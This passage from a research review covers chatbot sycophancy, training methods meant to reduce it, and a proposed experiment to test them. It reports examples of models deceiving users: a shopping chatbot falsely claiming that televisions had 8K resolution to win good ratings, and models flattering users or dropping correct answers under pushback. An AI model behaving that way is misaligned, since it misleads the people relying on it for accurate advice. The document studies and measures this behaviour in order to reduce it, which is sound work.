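Another approach keeps human ratings but changes when people give them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, so the customer would be pleased at first and discover the error only when the television arrived.

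Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) adds a step before the rating, in which a language model simulates what the customer buys and how the purchase turns out. The evaluator then rates the conversation knowing the outcome. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. In training, a language model also played the customer and the evaluator.

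The team then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Utility is −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
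| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the chatbots at first, so immediate ratings couldn't have shown which one was better. This is direct evidence that ratings can reward false answers and that better-informed ratings can largely fix the problem, at least in a shop with clear requirements.

Liang and colleagues also ran the original model and both trained models on a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 68.5 per cent, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0, and the one trained with hindsight 66.7. The order is as expected, but the differences are small. Hindsight training had taught the chatbot to be honest about products, but only a little of that carried over to disagreeing with users.

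Hindsight ratings also depend on consequences that somebody can simulate or wait for. A shopper soon finds out a television's resolution, but someone who takes bad pension advice may not find out for thirty years, and someone whose political views a chatbot has flattered may never find out.

### What human judgement still has to decide

Even a perfect reward for accuracy leaves much of a reply undecided. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of surviving for five years. A chatbot could put that figure in its first sentence, or first ask how much the patient wants to know. If both replies eventually lead the patient to a forecast of 30 per cent, a scoring rule gives them the same reward, so training needs some other signal to favour the kinder one.

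In the method of Band and colleagues, whoever writes the questions for the reader also decides what information matters in a reply. If all the questions about a medicine concern whether it works, a text that leaves out the side effects loses no reward. Even a reply made up entirely of true statements can mislead through which facts it includes. More questions would catch more omissions, but choosing the questions requires a view of what people need to know.

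Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest that the two kinds of judge have different strengths. Their decision model was better at estimating whether answers were correct, with a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 for a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The reward model did better on RM-Bench, which tests judges on pairs of better and worse responses, scoring 0.08 to the decision model's 0.16.

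### Replacing preferences or combining the two

For mathematics, a developer can drop preferences altogether. For a general chatbot, the fall in helpfulness that Lee and colleagues saw suggests that some reward for usefulness has to stay. The simplest combination adds the two:

reward = probability that the reply is correct + w × preference score

Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 higher on preference than an accurate one, which is about the gap when raters prefer the flattering reply 60 per cent of the time. If the preference score has a weight of w = 1, the accurate reply gets the higher reward only if its chance of being correct is more than 40 percentage points higher. With w = 0.25, the difference only has to exceed 10 points. With any positive weight, the flattering reply still gets the higher reward on some questions, mostly those where the judge is unsure. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o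 update may be an example of a poor balance between preference and correctness.

A developer could avoid the trade-off by using preferences only to choose between replies that are about equally likely to be correct. Raters would then influence tone and clarity but couldn't favor a less accurate reply because it agrees with them. This depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because if the judge rates a false reply as likely to be correct, raters could still choose it for its style.

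Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, combine human preferences with incentives for truthful reporting in one formula for scoring text. They search among proper scoring rules for the one closest to a reference score, such as a human rating. Human preferences can then affect which errors count most, but reporting something other than one's true belief still can't raise the expected score. In their experiments, the resulting scores matched human preferences better than earlier proper scores for text did. The experiments tested only the scoring of text, so the effect of training a chatbot on such a rule is still unknown.

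### Rewarding honest behaviour directly

Developers can also reward honesty without measuring calibration. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. A language model turned these descriptions into realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical trial that the chatbot cited earlier and asks about it. The criteria require the chatbot to withdraw the claim clearly and not to invent another source.

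The team replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. Compared with a model trained for equally long on the usual data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including one that measures sycophancy, and averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked, so the reward criteria mattered more than the subject matter.

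A model trained in these traits only on health conversations also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. A calibration reward would need transfer this broad if it could train only on questions with known answers, but nobody has shown that it achieves this.

This method applies to whole replies, including their tone, and it doesn't need an outcome for every question. In one test, a user with itchy eyes every spring demanded a definite diagnosis, not a list of possibilities. The comparison model replied that it was classic hay fever. The model trained on the traits also named hay fever, but added that it couldn't diagnose the user for certain online.

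Criteria like these can reward a chatbot for admitting doubt, but they don't measure whether the amount of doubt is right. Measuring that would require outcome labels, so a developer might use outcomes where they exist and written criteria elsewhere. The criteria still express somebody's idea of good behaviour. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues call the traits a starting point and write that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

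## What experiment would show that the method reduces sycophancy?

A convincing experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions, varying only the training signal, and then measure how much a user's stated opinion changes each copy's answers. It would also check that the copies still correct wrong answers when the user is right. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but existing studies include most of its parts.

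### Five versions of one model

| Version | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Ratings | RLHF, with a reward model trained on raters' choices |
| Right-or-wrong | RLVR, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Calibration | Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score |
| Supervised | The same Brier score, calculated directly from the answer key |
| Combined | The ratings reward plus the calibration reward |

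The ratings and right-or-wrong versions both learn by reinforcement and are rewarded only for their answers. If they differ in sycophancy, the likely cause is the switch from raters' opinions to facts. The right-or-wrong and calibration versions use the same answer key, so a difference between them shows the effect of rewarding accurate probabilities.

The supervised version lets us tell whether a benefit comes from reinforcement learning or from the labels. Antunes and colleagues showed that, in theory, the two versions should end up alike, but they differed slightly in *SanSi* (2026), which trained a decision model both ways. Accuracy was about 72 per cent with either method. Reinforcement learning produced a lower calibration error (7.6 points, compared with 9.3), but the model gave definite answers to 21.6 per cent of unanswerable questions, compared with 17.5 per cent after supervised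 training.

The combined version is the closest to a commercial chatbot. Comparing it with the ratings version shows whether a calibration reward helps when the developer still wants people to like the answers.

Because raters compare text and the supervised version needs probabilities, every version in the main trial would choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. A fixed template would turn the choice into a sentence for the raters, so tone and length couldn't sway them. A follow-up could let the models write freely.

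TypeSafe could run the trial with its own reward in the calibration version. Anyone else would have to use a published reward, which would test calibration rewards in general but not RLCD itself.

### Starting point and training questions

All five versions should start from a copy of the model that has been trained to imitate example answers but has had no preference training. The developers of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 have released such copies. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was already present at that stage, so researchers should report each version's change in sycophancy as well as its final level. They also estimate that the imitation stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, so a short round of RLHF might add little sycophancy.

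Half of the training questions would include a user's opinion. To get realistic opinions, the researchers could ask each rater for an answer, put that answer in the prompt, and then have the same rater choose between two responses without seeing the answer key. Some raters would then judge responses to their own misconceptions, as real users do. The researchers would also learn how often users are right on each subject.

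The experiment should include a second calibration version, trained on the same questions with the user's opinions removed. Calibration training normally uses questions without opinions, so this version would show whether any benefit carries over to conversations in which the user states one.

Two more controls would be easy to add. The first is a copy of the model given neutral extra training, as in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, which helps to separate the effects of the reward from those of training in general. The second is the starting model, which should take the tests with a written instruction, such as the one in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) to update more for reliable sources and less for unreliable ones. If an instruction like that works as well as retraining, developers have little reason to retrain.

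### Right opinions, wrong opinions and no opinion

The experiment would ask each test question three ways: with no user opinion, with a user who supports the right answer, and with a user who supports a plausible wrong one. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one after the user supports the wrong answer counts as a wrongful change, and switching from a wrong answer to the right one after the user supports it counts as an accepted correction.

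A model can be bad both at keeping right answers under pushback and at correcting wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned 42 and 43 per cent of their right answers under pushback. When they started out wrong, the same pushback led them to the right answer only 12.5 and 14 per cent of the time.

Some of the correct opinions that users state in the experiment should come with evidence, since a model can reasonably ignore a bare assertion. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models a reference note that supported the correct answer. Presenting the same note as the user's own claim made all four models less likely to correct themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, corrected 61 per cent of its wrong answers after reading the reference note, but only 54 per cent when the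 note appeared to come from the user.

The trial should also attribute some opinions to a third person. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, show why. They trained a small Llama model on those of its own estimates that best followed Bayes' rule, then measured how far opinions moved its log-odds:

| Effect on log-odds | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A third person's opinion | −0.04 | 0.66 |
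| Extra effect when the opinion is the user's | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| User's opinion compared with no opinion | 1.16 | 0.78 |

The user's opinion still moved the model by 0.78, and the model had started to follow third parties, so the middle row alone wrongly suggests that training nearly eliminated sycophancy. When the researchers asked for each probability five times instead of once, the total effect of the user's opinion rose after training, from 0.51 to 0.77. Researchers should therefore decide how they will ask for probabilities before anyone sees a trial's results.

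Models also change their answers when nobody objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay each conversation with the user's objection deleted and subtract the changes that still occur. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26 per cent of its answers without any objection.

The comparison also has to use the same questions for every version. Suppose two versions answer the same 600 questions correctly at first, then change 15 per cent of those answers to wrong ones. One version also answers 100 harder questions correctly at first, then changes 40 per cent of those answers to wrong ones. Its rate is 130 out of 700, or 18.6 per cent, so it looks more sycophantic only because it initially answered more questions correctly.

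### Measuring the pull of an opinion

Counting changed answers misses shifts in the model's confidence that leave its answer the same. So the trial should also measure the shift in log-odds and compare it with the shift that the source's stated reliability warrants.

Training can change a model's answers both with and without the opinion, and Guo and colleagues, who tested hints from professors and dogs, give a formula for separating the two:

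final shift = shift before training + change in answers with the hint − change in answers without it

All the terms are in log-odds. The table applies this to invented probabilities for a wrong answer that the user supports:

| | Without the opinion | With the opinion | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 73% | 2.0 |
| After training | 18% | 55% | 1.7 |

Sycophancy barely decreases here, because the opinion influences the model almost as much after training as before. With the opinion, the wrong answer's probability falls from 73 to 55 per cent, mainly because the model became less likely to choose that answer even without the opinion.

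Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model was nearly undecided than when it was certain. Calibration training can lower a model's initial confidence, so the researchers should compare the versions on questions where they start out similarly confident.

These measurements require a lot of compute for models that reason before answering, because estimating the probabilities takes hundreds of samples per prompt. At 200 samples, testing 900 questions in three forms would take 540,000 responses for each trained model. Reading the probabilities directly from a list of options avoids this sampling.

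A larger response to evidence isn't necessarily a better one. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the model whose estimates changed most in response to evidence also had the worst Brier score. The trial could borrow a method from *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which pairs a sentence that strengthens a hypothesis with one that weakens it. The Brier score should cover both kinds of sentence, because a model that moves towards whatever it reads last would do well if tested only on sentences that strengthen the hypothesis.

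### Endorsed claims and popular mistakes

Researchers should measure calibration separately for claims the user endorses and claims the user doesn't, because a model can defer to users and still appear well calibrated overall.

The experiment should include a separate set of questions on which raters prefer the wrong answer. Choosing this set takes two groups of raters. If ten people with no real preference compare the answers to a question, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least six will pick the wrong one. A second group can confirm which preferences are real.

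Most of these questions should include no user opinion, so that they test for preference-driven errors that aren't sycophantic. The ratings version should get worse on those questions, and the right-or-wrong and calibration versions should get better. If the ratings version doesn't get worse, the trial hasn't produced the errors the method is supposed to prevent, so it can't show whether the method prevents them.

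### New subjects, repeated pushback and longer training

Good calibration often fails to carry over to new kinds of question. The small decision model in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) had a calibration error of about 1.4 points on familiar questions and up to 22 on question formats it hadn't seen. The test should therefore include some topics and some ways of stating an opinion that were absent from training.

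The wording of the pushback can change which model looks most sycophantic. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared a user who states the opposite opinion with one who objects without naming an answer:

| Model | Effect of an opposing opinion (points) | Effect of a mild objection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 22 |

Across ten models, rankings based on opposing opinions were almost unrelated to rankings based on objections, so a trial that used only one wording could pick the wrong winner.

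The user should also keep pressing their opinion for several turns, because a version that keeps its answer the first time may still give in later. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that all three models gave in more often over several rounds than after a single stated opinion.

Finally, the researchers should test copies of both the ratings and calibration versions saved at several points in training. Training harder on ratings should keep amplifying an error that raters prefer, as Shapira and colleagues explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, whereas a proper scoring rule has a fixed target. If the gap in sycophancy between the two versions widens with training, that would be much better evidence for the theory than a gap at one arbitrary stopping point.

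### What existing benchmarks miss

No existing benchmark covers all of this, but several cover parts of it. Two of the best known are SycEval, which challenges a model's answers with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), benchmarks of this kind fix the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, so they can't show how much these choices affect the result.

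| Test | What it contributes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Rebuttals of increasing force on questions with known answers | How far the model should move, given the user's reliability |
| ELEPHANT | Flattery and validation in realistic advice | Outcome labels |
| Pander Score, by Botas and colleagues | Shifts in the belief that ordinary prose expresses | Repeated pushback, and whether a model still responds to new evidence |
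| BASIL, by Atwell and colleagues | Separate effects of the user and a third person | Whether the model's initial probabilities are accurate |
| Two-turn test by Ma and colleagues | Wrongful changes and accepted corrections side by side | Shifts too small to change the answer |
| Replays by Huang and Zhang | Wording, initial confidence and a control without pushback | The shift that the source's reliability warrants |

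*FIGS* (2026) offers useful rules for grading the free-text follow-up. One covers a model that reverses its position under pressure even though the user has given no new reasons. Another covers a reply that opens by supporting the user's preferred conclusion and mentions the real problem only later, perhaps in brackets. A grader who checked only whether the reply contained a correct statement would miss the second failure.

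### How many questions?

Suppose the ratings version wrongly changes 20 per cent of its right answers, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 15 per cent in the calibration version. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Each version then needs this many questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

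The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The experiment can use only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion, so if it gets 60 per cent right, the researchers have to write 1,500. Smaller effects require far more questions. A fall from 20 to 18 per cent would take about 6,000 usable ones to detect.

The calculation assumes that each version gets different questions. If they share questions, the comparison depends on those where only one version makes a wrongful change. Suppose both versions make wrongful changes on 12 per cent of questions, only the ratings version on 8 per cent, and only the calibration version on 3 per cent. The totals are still 20 and 15 per cent, but about 340 shared questions are enough. If the two versions' mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict, sharing questions does not reduce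 the number each version must answer.

Other requirements push the number up:

- **Several comparisons.** Dividing the 5 per cent risk among four planned comparisons raises the figure for separate questions from 900 to about 1,280.
- **Accepted corrections.** If the versions accept about 60 per cent of corrections, ruling out a fall of 5 points takes about 1,200 questions that they first get wrong, even with a one-sided test.
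- **Usable questions.** *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports no pushback results for Gemma 2 9B, because only 12 examples qualified. A small pilot would reveal such a problem early.

Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the rate of wrongful changes has a standard deviation of 3 points across repeats of the same training, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, nearly as large as the effect the researchers are looking for. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce this to 1.9 points.

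### Results that would count against the method

The researchers should write down in advance which results would count as failure. The table lists the main ones:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Calibration error falls, but opinions pull as hard as before | Better probabilities, same sycophancy |
| Wrongful changes fall, and so do accepted corrections | A more stubborn model |
| The right-or-wrong version improves as much | Labels help, but rewarding probabilities adds nothing |
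| The supervised version improves as much | The labels and scoring rule help, but reinforcement learning isn't necessary |
| The improvement disappears with new subjects or wordings | The model learned the training format |
| The combined version is no better than the ratings version | The benefit doesn't survive preference training at the chosen weight |

Training a model to resist sycophancy can also make it stubborn. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it wrongly changed its answers fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes after reading a supporting note fell by 54. Training it both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones improved both behaviors on three of four datasets, but the same training improved both on only one dataset for Qwen3-8B. In a study of in-context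 updating, Shapira and colleagues tested instructions against sycophancy and found that larger drops in deference to users tended to come with larger drops in the tendency to follow reliable sources.

In theory, a calibration reward should avoid this problem, and the trial would show whether it does. If the calibration version made fewer wrongful changes only by ignoring users in general, its Brier score should be worse on questions where the user's opinion is right. A developer who tested only wrong opinions would miss this.
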